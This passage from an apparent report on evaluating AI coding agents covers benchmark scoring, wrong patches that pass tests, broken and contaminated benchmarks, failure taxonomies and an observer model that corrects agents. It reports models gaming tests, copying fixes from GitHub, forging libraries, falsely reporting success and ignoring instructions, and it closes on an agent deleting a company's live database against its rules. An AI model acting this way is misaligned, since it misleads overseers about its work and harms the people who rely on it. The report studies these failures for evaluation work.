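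| Real-SWE | A short request, private code and company services | Fully resolved runs | 33.8% |
| SWE-CoWork | A brief handoff and access to colleagues | Completed assignments | 7.9% |

The 33.8% on Real-SWE counts only complete results, while the 63.7% on ExpertCrowd-SWE includes partial credit, so the difference doesn't show that Real-SWE is harder. Astra received full credit in only 23.4% of its ExpertCrowd-SWE runs, which is lower than the Real-SWE figure. Even comparing full-credit rates is unreliable, because the two sets of tasks have different requirements and graders.

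The benchmarks also use different harnesses. Real-SWE runs each model in a commercial coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. ExpertCrowd-SWE uses one platform but gives each model the type of tools its provider supports. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which covers an earlier version of FrontierCode, lists several harnesses and reports each model at its best reasoning setting. A model's rank can also change between benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 finished 17 points behind Astra on ExpertCrowd-SWE but 5 points ahead on Real-SWE, although Real-SWE has so few tasks that the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

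It is safest to compare models on the same benchmark and with the same scoring rule. Someone choosing an agent should look for the benchmark whose starting information and standard of completion most closely match those of their own work.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs, rather than by lines of code. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the horizon was about an hour.

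This is rapid progress, but a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take a programmer that long, or about three working days. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, the model would reach 95% reliability only on tasks of about two hours. Actual tasks may not follow that pattern, so the estimate only illustrates how much the horizon depends on the required reliability.

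The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily for longer ones. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

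The doubling time of METR’s time horizon is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to faster people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

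METR also gave models work that is harder to check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. This helps explain why models with long time horizons still complete few of the assignments in SWE-CoWork, where much of the work is finding out what to build. Many of these assignments would also probably take a person much longer than 27 hours.

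### Extending code that an agent wrote

New features build on earlier ones, so poorly structured code can pass its current tests but make the next change harder, as with `reserved_by`. In ProgramBench, the models tended to put whole programs in a single file and write longer functions than the original developers did. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same with one program in the comparison by Lyu and colleagues. Such files are harder for people to review, and an agent may need to read more code to make a small change. But both studies examined finished programs, so they do not show whether the code gets worse with each extension.

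Measuring that requires putting the same code through several rounds of changes. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this by adding requirements at each stage. The tests for the new requirements must fail on the previous stage's reference solution and pass on those for the current stage and all later ones. For example, an agent that adds reservations for several items would have to keep single-item reservations working. This catches lost features, but a messy program that passes all the tests would get the same result as a clean one. Measuring quality would also require tracking function size, duplicated code or how much work each new change takes.

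Agents also have to continue work that another agent left unfinished. *SWE-Residual* (2026) collects 165 unfinished solutions to tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE. Of these, 147 still passed every test that had passed before the first agent started, and 88 failed only one to three tests. Unfinished work can therefore look nearly complete, and an agent that trusts the existing code may miss what remains. The examples were selected, so these figures are not failure rates for agents in general.

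For a feature that will grow, the owner should therefore review the stored data and the main interfaces before the agent builds on them. Replacing `reserved_by` with a list of reservations is a small edit on the first day, but after customers have used the feature for months, it also puts their existing reservations at risk.

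## Checking whether a patch that passes the tests is correct

The `reserved_by` field passes its test only because the test has a single customer. A small repair can pass for a similar reason. Suppose an agent takes the shop's discount to be a percentage and writes:

```python
def apply_discount(price, discount):
    return price * (1 - discount / 100)
```

The reproduction test checks that `apply_discount(100, 20)` returns 80. The code passes because 20 off and 20% off are the same on a price of 100. But a voucher of 5 on a bill of 50 should give 45, and this code gives 47.50 because it takes off 5%.

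The patch is plausible because it passes the available tests, but it is incorrect because it doesn't do what the shop needs. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in Defects4J. A Java library had to turn text into a number, and the developers' fix returns a whole number unless the text has a decimal point. The relevant tests check only decimal numbers such as 4.5, so a patch that always returns a decimal type also passes.

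A patch can be correct without matching the developers' code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed from the developers' versions. People also disagree about which patches are correct. In another study the paper cites, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. Any figure for the share of wrong patches therefore depends on who judged them and by what rule.

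### How much a pass tells you

Let p be the share of an agent's patches that are correct, and f the share of wrong patches that the tests accept. If the tests accept every correct patch, the probability that a passing patch is correct is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

Suppose the tests accept every correct patch and 20% of wrong ones. If 50 of 100 patches are correct, the tests accept those 50 and 10 wrong ones, so 83% of the passing patches are correct. If only 20 are correct, the tests accept those 20 and 16 wrong ones, so 56% of the passing patches are correct. A patch that passes the tests is therefore less likely to be correct if the bug is hard, because agents write fewer correct patches for hard bugs.

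An agent that keeps making independent attempts until one passes will eventually submit a patch for nearly every bug, but in the second case 44% of those patches will still be wrong. With older repair tools, a patch that passed the tests was even less likely to be correct, because nearly all their candidates were wrong. Wu and colleagues cite a collection of 1,988 patches from one such tool, PraPR, that passed the tests, of which only 83 were correct.

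Tests can also reject correct patches. If they reject a share r of them, the pass rate is

p(1 − r) + f(1 − p)

Suppose half of the patches are correct, and the tests pass 20% of the wrong patches and reject 20% of the correct ones. The pass rate is then 50%, the same as the true share of correct patches, but a fifth of the passing patches are wrong. A benchmark score can therefore be about right overall even when the tests give the wrong result for many individual patches.

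### Adding stronger tests

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) tested 877 patches that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed its tests. They ran every test file in each project, not just those that the original fix had changed. This exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%) and lowered the agents' resolve rates by 4.5 percentage points on average. In the shop example, the percentage patch would be rejected in the same way if someone ran the voucher test.

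Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that no existing test would catch. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the agent's patch and the developers' patch and has it write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to remove tests whose results vary between runs. It found that 260 of the 877 patches behaved differently from the developers' patches, and 215 of those 260 had passed all the developers' tests.

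One of these patches was for a bug in SymPy. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with real coordinates raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test checked that creating such a point raised an error.

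A patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix is not always wrong. Suppose an agent fixes the discount bug with `return price - abs(discount)`, where `abs` drops the minus sign. Both the discount test and the voucher test pass, even with the old workaround still in `invoice.py`. But `apply_discount(50, -5)` now gives 45, whereas the developers' version gives 55. The customer's complaint doesn't mention negative discounts, so it doesn't show which result is correct.

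Wang and colleagues also found it hard to judge whether patches were correct. They examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Counting only the patches they were certain about, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. If all the uncertain ones were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%. Among the 77, the difference came from an extra change by the agent in 21 cases and from a missing change in only 4, so unrequested edits deserve particular attention in a review.

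*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also compares patches with the developers' fix, using model-written tests. It found 36 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and Verified with insufficient tests. In one task, the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data in either of two inputs. The original test left data out of both inputs, so a patch could pass even if it failed when only one input had missing data. The researchers also repaired the script that reads test results from the log, which had misread test names that ran over two lines. The new tests and the repaired script exposed 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes. These corrections changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard.

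*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest of these estimates. Its system writes tests for code that the existing tests miss, then generates plausible but wrong patches and writes tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed from the top 30 agents on Verified and lowered the best score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of those rejected patches may have been correct, because the system could see the developers' fix when it wrote the tests. Wu and colleagues report finding tests tied to details of that fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revising or removing them before the main evaluation. An older study of Defects4J patches suggests how often such rejections are mistaken. Generated tests flagged 16 patches that people had judged correct, and a recheck found that 10 were wrong and 6 were correct.

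A reasonable estimate is therefore that 10 to 20 percent of the patches that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified are wrong, though none of these studies covers the latest models. The share is probably higher among patches that have passed only the agent's own tests.

### What reviewers accept

Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, tested an agent called Passerine on 178 bugs from Google's own code. It had 20 attempts at each bug, using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers then read the passing patches and counted one as valid if it behaved the same as the developers' fix. The table gives the share of bugs with at least one such patch:

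| Who or what reported the bug | Bugs | Plausible patch | Valid patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Tools that detect memory and threading errors | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| A tool that finds tests whose result depends on their order | 50 | 68% | 24% |

Across both kinds of machine-reported bug, the agent found a plausible patch for 73% and a valid one for 43%. The gap is widest for the order-dependent tests because the check ran them only in the one order that had failed, so a patch could fix that order and leave the dependence in place. For bugs that people reported, the check was a test the developers had written for the fix. These percentages somewhat overstate the agent's usefulness, since a programmer would still have to find the valid patch among 20 attempts.

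In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified issues. They decided whether they would merge each patch without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, though the projects had merged them all, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

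Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Models scored 24 points lower on average when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the automatic grader. Some rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, while others were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The `abs` patch might belong to the second group, because it works for every current caller but leaves the code with two opposite ways of passing a discount.

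The study doesn't show that half of all passing patches are wrong. The agents had no chance to respond to a review, as a human contributor would, and METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the problems. The models date from 2024 and 2025. But the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual. METR also found that acceptance was rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but this result largely disappears when the comparison includes only the best model of each period.

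### Qualities that tests do not cover

Part of what maintainers object to is measurable. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-NFI*, collected 188 tasks from real changes that improved Python code without altering what it does. They wrote 92 automatic rules on documentation, error handling, library use, style and program logic. One rule forbids catching every possible error without naming any, for example, and another limits the number of branches in a function. An agent's score for one of these areas is

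(rules met after the change − rules met before) / rules in that area

If a change meets one more of the 14 logic rules, the logic score rises by 7.1 percentage points.

Each task also has checks that the code still works as before. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed all of these checks in only 70.0% of its valid outputs. So even when an agent is only asked to tidy up code, the result needs the same testing as a bug fix.

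Among outputs that passed those checks, agents often matched the developers. Codex outscored them on error handling, library use and style. Every agent scored lower on logic, but the best averaged 1.3 points against the developers' 1.5, a very small gap on this scale. The rules also don't measure whether a person would find the new code easier to follow, so this benchmark complements METR's review but can't replace it.

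### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because correct patches can fail its tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks (about 82, or 16% of the full benchmark). The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to pass.

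In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In one task, the agent had to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, show type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. The issue never mentions that name, so an agent could make the diagrams correct and still fail with an import error before any test had run. Such tasks remained in Verified even though SWE-bench's original filter was meant to remove them and three engineers had reviewed each task.

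In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task did not describe. One SymPy task was to fix `nthroot_mod`, which solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p but missed the solution x = 0. The developers had fixed that problem and two others in the same change. The benchmark kept the tests for all three but included only one of the issue texts. Models often fixed the problem they had been given and failed on the other two.

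METR found fewer mistakes of this kind. Its maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the grader on 27 issues and would have accepted a patch for only one. With so few issues, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 19%. The two results are also compatible because a task can have unfair tests even when a particular patch for it is wrong, especially if an older model wrote the patch.

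### Remembered and copied answers

Unfair tests can also reveal that a model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. One of them, a Django task, needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly require. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

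OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the text for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task from its identification number alone. This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained from it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) quotes notes about memorisation from the later release announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

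Contamination and weak tests need different remedies. Newly written tasks make it less likely that a model remembers the answer, but their tests may still be weak. Better tests don't address contamination, because a remembered fix will usually pass them.

An agent with internet access can look up the fix instead of remembering it. For MemDev-Bench, Chen and colleagues measured the effect on their 344 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using an agent without a memory system. With unrestricted web access, the agent resolved 93.3%, often by retrieving the original fix. When the researchers told it not to look for solutions and blocked search engines and code-hosting sites, it resolved 73.2%, or about 69 fewer tasks. Some of the difference may come from losing legitimate documentation, but the higher score is clearly useless as a measure of repair ability.

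### How broken tasks coexisted with a score of 80%

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It has 731 public tasks, which usually need larger changes. The best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated those tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, which classed 27.4% of the benchmark as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and their reviews gave a figure of 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

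An incomplete patch can pass when the tests check only part of the requested change. The agents found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Because some faults make a task easier in this way, the highest possible score isn't simply the share of tasks that aren't broken. It would be about 70% only if nobody could pass a broken task.

This explains only part of the 80.3%. Even excluding those easier tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark had unfair tests or misleading descriptions. An honest agent that failed all of these tasks and solved every other one would score about 75% to 77%, so models must have passed some of them too. An agent can guess an unstated name by following the project's conventions, or remember it from training.

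An agent can also pass the tests by copying the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

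Dan and colleagues, several of whom work for the benchmark's maker, Scale AI, then revised it. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks:

| Main fault | Tasks | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description omits | 141 | Lowers it |
| Description contradicts the tests | 15 | Lowers it |
| Description gives away the solution | 22 | Raises it |
| Tests miss part of the change | 34 | Raises it |
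| Grading script or environment can decide the result | 247 | Lowers it |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The total is much higher than OpenAI's 30% partly because it includes 223 tasks where only the grading files needed changes. Many of those faults would rarely have altered a result, but others were severe. In one task that added a cache, a program that never stored or returned anything could pass because the tests covered only the error cases.

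To check a rewritten description, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote the code from the new text. The team kept the new text only if that code passed the hidden tests. On the 642 remaining tasks, with internet access blocked, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% and the weakest of 11 systems resolved 87.2%. Flaws in the benchmark therefore probably caused most of the strong models' failures on the old version. However, the team had removed 89 faulty tasks, and the 99.4% could still include remembered answers because the public fixes are older than the models.

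### Reviewing one patch

The order below puts cheap checks before those that need a person's judgement:

1. Before reading the patch, write down what the issue requires, with at least one input and result that the agent's tests do not contain. For the discount bug, a price of 50 and a discount of 5 should give 45.
2. Apply the patch to a fresh copy of the project and test it there. When some agents in the trials by Dan and colleagues could not download a library, they forged one in their own environment. The tests passed there and failed in a clean copy.
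3. Run the new test with the fix and without it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at speed improvements by coding agents that projects had merged, and in 17 of 28 cases the accompanying tests also passed on the old code.
4. Run the project's whole test suite, and read every test that the patch changed or deleted. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking that a modified test still contains an assertion and finding out which part of the code the new tests exercise.
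5. Try the input from step 1, a missing or extreme value, and an input that should still produce an error.
6. Read the patch to see whether it repairs the cause or only hides the symptom. Ask for the removal of any change that the issue does not need.
7. Check that the code follows the project's conventions, and send it back with comments if it does not. If the correct behaviour is still unclear, ask the person who reported the issue.

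The first five steps may take only a few minutes for a small fix. They matter most for hard bugs, where passing the tests is the weakest evidence that a patch is correct.

### Reading one benchmark score

1. Find out what counts as a success, how many attempts the agent had, and whether it could see the grading tests.
2. Check which version of the benchmark the score comes from and whether anyone has audited its tasks for both weak and unfair tests. New tasks need this too. *TestJack* (2026) found incomplete descriptions in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, whose authors had written the descriptions from scratch.
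3. Compare the date when the solutions became public with the end of the model's training.
4. Look for a statement that the agent had no access to code-hosting sites or later commits, and that the grader ran the patch in a clean copy.
5. Look for a second score on the tasks that passed an audit. Ganhotra argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail" and points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate older scores from them.
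6. Compare any lead with the uncertainty. On the revised SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, but their 95% intervals overlap almost completely.
7. Have the people who maintain your own code review a random sample of passing patches for it. Even if all 20 patches in a sample are correct, as many as 14% of the agent's passing patches could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

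## Recognising how a run goes wrong

A rejected patch or a low score shows that an agent failed, but not where. To find out, someone has to read the trajectory, and the most obvious mistake in it is often a late one. Suppose an agent working on the discount bug leaves this record:

| Step | What the agent did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for "bill" and opened `billing.py`, which prints the bill | Found a line that displays the total |
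| 2 | Edited that line to subtract the discount | Discount test fails with `assert 120 == 80` |
| 3–7 | Rewrote the same line five times | The same failure each time |
| 8 | Reported that the failing test was unrelated, and stopped | `pricing.py` still has the bug |

"Wrong location at step 1" is a more useful label for this run than "false report". The unchanged failure message is evidence of the wrong location, because the test calls `apply_discount` directly and no edit to `billing.py` can affect it. A reviewer who labelled the run a false report might add a check at the end, and the next run would still start in the wrong file.

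*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labelling the first mistake that materially changed the agent's path to success. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* describes a similar review of 263 failures, with secondary labels for later problems such as further edits to code that was already broken. The first mistake can also come from outside the run, such as a misapplied memory or another agent's failure to do what it said it would.

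No controlled experiment shows that this way of labelling leads to better agents, but there is good reason to look for errors early in a run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 command-line trajectories from seven frontier models in *Failure as a Process*. Most failures came from errors in what the agent knew or believed. They typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover.

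### Seven failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign in the trajectory | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | Edits leave the failure message unchanged | Follow the failing call through the code before editing |
| Wrong diagnosis | The patch suppresses an error without explaining it | Have the agent state a cause, predict a result from it and test the prediction |
| Repeated actions | The same command or edit three times with the same result | Interrupt, record what failed and ask for a different approach |
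| Ignored instruction | The agent changes a file or skips a step against the user's request | Repeat the request word for word, and block forbidden files in the harness |
| Tool error never recovered from | The next call repeats the faulty argument | Return an example of a valid call, or repair the environment |
| Stopping too early | No relevant test runs after the last edit | Have the harness require one before it accepts the patch |
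| False report of success | No command output supports the final message | Rerun the test outside the agent's control |

The first two are easy to confuse. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*. In the code checker pylint, an issue described a faulty "verbose" option. The agent searched for that word and edited a file that listed the options, but the bug was in three other files that process command-line arguments. In SymPy, an agent found the line that crashed and made it tolerate an empty input. The real fault was in another file, which should never have passed an empty input.

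Stopping too early and reporting false success also overlap. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of evolving features, separates runs that end after a successful check from those that end with no check, or after the agent has dismissed or ignored a failure. When an agent dismisses a failing test as an old problem, running that test on the original code shows whether it failed before the agent's changes. The agent's confidence is a poor substitute for running the test. Zhang and colleagues, who built PMCoder, cite a study in which agents predicted success on 77% of tasks and achieved it on 22%.

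### What failed benchmark runs have in common

Liu and colleagues examined 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified that at least one of three systems had failed to resolve. The systems were Agentless and two agents, OpenHands and Anthropic's own, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At least two annotators read each case. In total, they found 342 failures, which they sorted into 25 kinds under nine headings.

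Just over half of Agentless's failed issues contained a localisation error. About half of the agents' failed issues contained an error in testing and revising the patch, such as misreading test output or making the same edit repeatedly. Agentless has no testing and revision stage, which partly explains the difference. For OpenHands, the share of failures in testing and revision rose from 27% on easy tasks to 64% on hard ones, but the sample had only 20 hard issues.

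The annotators attributed about 65% of the failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the environment, so giving the agent more context would probably have fixed only a minority of them.

A long run is a useful warning of failure. With OpenHands, 80% of successful runs ended within 25 rounds, while 80% of failed runs ended within 54. Stopping every run at 25 rounds would lose a fifth of the successes, so it is better to review runs at that point than to cut them off.

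Liu and colleagues tested such a review by having a second copy of the model, with the list of failure types in its prompt, comment on the agent's plan before any edits and check the run periodically. With this reviewer, the agent resolved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to resolve. OpenHands with the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and no reviewer resolved seven. The researchers did not report rerunning the original agent, which would probably have solved a few by chance. They had also drawn up the list of failure types partly from these issues.

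Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, looked at individual steps instead. They took 40 trajectories each from RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands, 2,822 steps in all, and labelled how each thought, action and result related to the next. The table gives percentages of the relevant pairs, for successful runs first and failed runs second:

| Pattern | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
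|---|---|---|---|
| Action repeats the previous one | 5.3 / 11.3 | 0.5 / 1.3 | 0 / 7.3 |
| Action does not match the agent's stated thought | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 3.5 | 0 / 4.8 |
| Result has no influence on the next action | 0.9 / 6.5 | 2.7 / 5.3 | 21.7 / 27.2 |
| Agent misreads the result | 4.0 / 3.3 | 2.8 / 3.3 | 0 / 0 |

For every agent, the first three patterns are more common in failed runs than in successful ones. The paper also claims this about misread results, but its figures are mixed. Each agent had only about ten successful runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

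A mismatch between an agent's thought and its action is rare but can waste many steps. On one bug, RepairAgent had the correct patch available by step 6, but it had submitted an empty patch while trying to refine its fix, and the confusion kept it working until step 38. Such mismatches appeared in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and only one of its ten successful runs, but the failed runs were nearly twice as long and so had more chances to contain one.

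### Failures in daily use at Meta

Benchmarks contain few user instructions to ignore. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, studied a coding agent that thousands of Meta's developers use. They read hundreds of sessions that users had marked with a "dislike" and found three main classes of misbehaviour: departing from the request, reasoning problems (mainly loops) and failed tool calls. They then had a language model look for these in about 42,900 sessions from five weeks of ordinary use, and made a separate comparison of two models:

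| Misbehaviour | All sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Repeated tool failures | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Loops | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

About 29% of sessions had at least one of these problems. The team required the classifying model to have a precision of at least 80%, so up to a fifth of the flags behind this figure could be false. Because the categories came from complaints, they leave out failures that users did not notice, such as a plausible but wrong patch.

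Wink is a system that tries to correct the agent during the run. At fixed intervals, an observer model reads the trajectory so far while the agent keeps working. If it detects a problem, the harness adds a short instruction, hidden from the user, to the agent's conversation. In one case, the user had asked for a particular review tool, but the agent started reading the code itself. The observer flagged this, and the agent then ran the tool.

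A judging model counted a run as recovered if the misbehaviour did not return and the agent made clear progress in the next 15 steps. By this measure, 90.9% of the 5,194 sessions with a single intervention recovered, as did 79.1% of the 5,360 sessions with several. Loops had the highest recovery rate after one intervention (94.3%) but the lowest when the agent needed more (73.8%). Among the failed recoveries that the team read, the agent ignored the guidance in 37% and ended the task too early in 22%.

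The 90.9% figure has no comparison group, and Nanda and colleagues saw agents recover before delayed guidance arrived. Their experiments with a comparison group found smaller effects. The observer detected misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it only watched and in 15.1% when it also gave guidance. In a 15-day trial on half of all traffic, Wink reduced the tool failure rate by 4.2%, tokens per session by 5.3% and interventions by engineers by 4.2%. These averages include the many sessions that needed no help, so the benefit in affected sessions was probably larger. None of these figures measures whether the code was correct.

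### Where the studies agree

The studies agree most clearly that some agents keep acting without using what they have just seen. Liu and colleagues found repeated edits with no progress, Bouzenia and Pradel found repeated actions and unused results, and Nanda and colleagues found loops and uncorrected tool calls. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) describes an automatic review of 60 failed SWE-bench runs, which produced categories that included agents stuck on one approach, wrong strategies and execution errors.

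The taxonomies differ partly because the researchers could see different things. The benchmark researchers had the developers' fix, so they could recognise a wrong location. Nanda and colleagues had real users' instructions but no reference fix, so the lack of wrong locations in their list doesn't show that these are rare at Meta. These percentages also don't predict the failures of another team's agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a project whose first list of categories omitted the failures that were most common in its own logs. A team should therefore read some of its own failed runs before borrowing a list.

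There is less evidence about which failures newer models have reduced. At Meta, Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Sonnet 4.5 and made fewer unrequested changes, but it looped more often. Tool failures did not change measurably. Developers may have given the two models different work. Zhao and colleagues found early mistaken beliefs in frontier models, which suggests that wrong diagnoses are still common.

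### Passing the test while violating the task

An agent can also pass a test by going against what the user asked for. Suppose the issue says that a discount of 20 on a price of 100 should give 80, but someone has changed the test to expect 70. Correct code fails this test, so any agent that passes it has not done what the issue asked.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered existing benchmarks in this way and told the models to prioritise the written task. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On short contest problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%.

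In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran newer models on the contest problems. With one altered result, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60. None passed a problem with contradictory tests. These figures show that gaming does not simply rise or fall with a model's ability. Sonnet 5.5 is not necessarily worse than GPT-5, which was tested with different tools.

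Models also game ordinary benchmarks. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs and counted a violation only with evidence that the agent had knowingly cheated in a way that affected its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation changed as follows:

| Company | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
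|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The exact differences are unreliable because the runs did not all have the same access to the internet or to project history. A model that stops cheating may also fail a task and drop out of the count, but this explains little of the fall in Anthropic's rate, because Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, rates were much lower for all the models compared, and the highest was 12.8%, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

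Instructions can reduce gaming considerably, though not equally for every model:

| Change | Model and tasks | Tasks gamed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and explain if a test contradicts the task | GPT-5, contest problems | 92%, 1% |
| The same instruction | o3, contest problems | over 85%, 33% |
| A similar instruction | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66%, 54% |
| An option to stop and call for a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54%, 9% |
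| The same option | o3, SWE-bench | 49%, 12% |
| "This session is recorded." | Sonnet 5.5, contest problems | 37%, 10% |
| Do not special-case tests | Sonnet 5.5, contest problems | 37%, 2% |

The option to call for a person had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. An instruction also helped Claude Mythos Preview, lowering its reward-hacking rate on impossible coding problems from 37.5% to 20%, according to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on that model.

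Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost zero but also lowered scores on the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved more of the agents' legitimate performance than hiding them did. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly gamed tasks by editing the tests, but it did not prevent every kind of gaming.

The instruction should be there from the start. In 16 of the 55 gamed runs that Ghosh examined, the agent had written the gaming code before running any test, and a series of failed tests did not predict gaming. Asking for a report at the end also helps. When Ghosh asked the models what they had changed and what the user should know, they disclosed the problem in all 55 cases. Without that question, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cases, mostly because they wrote no visible text.

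### An agent that deleted a company's database

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

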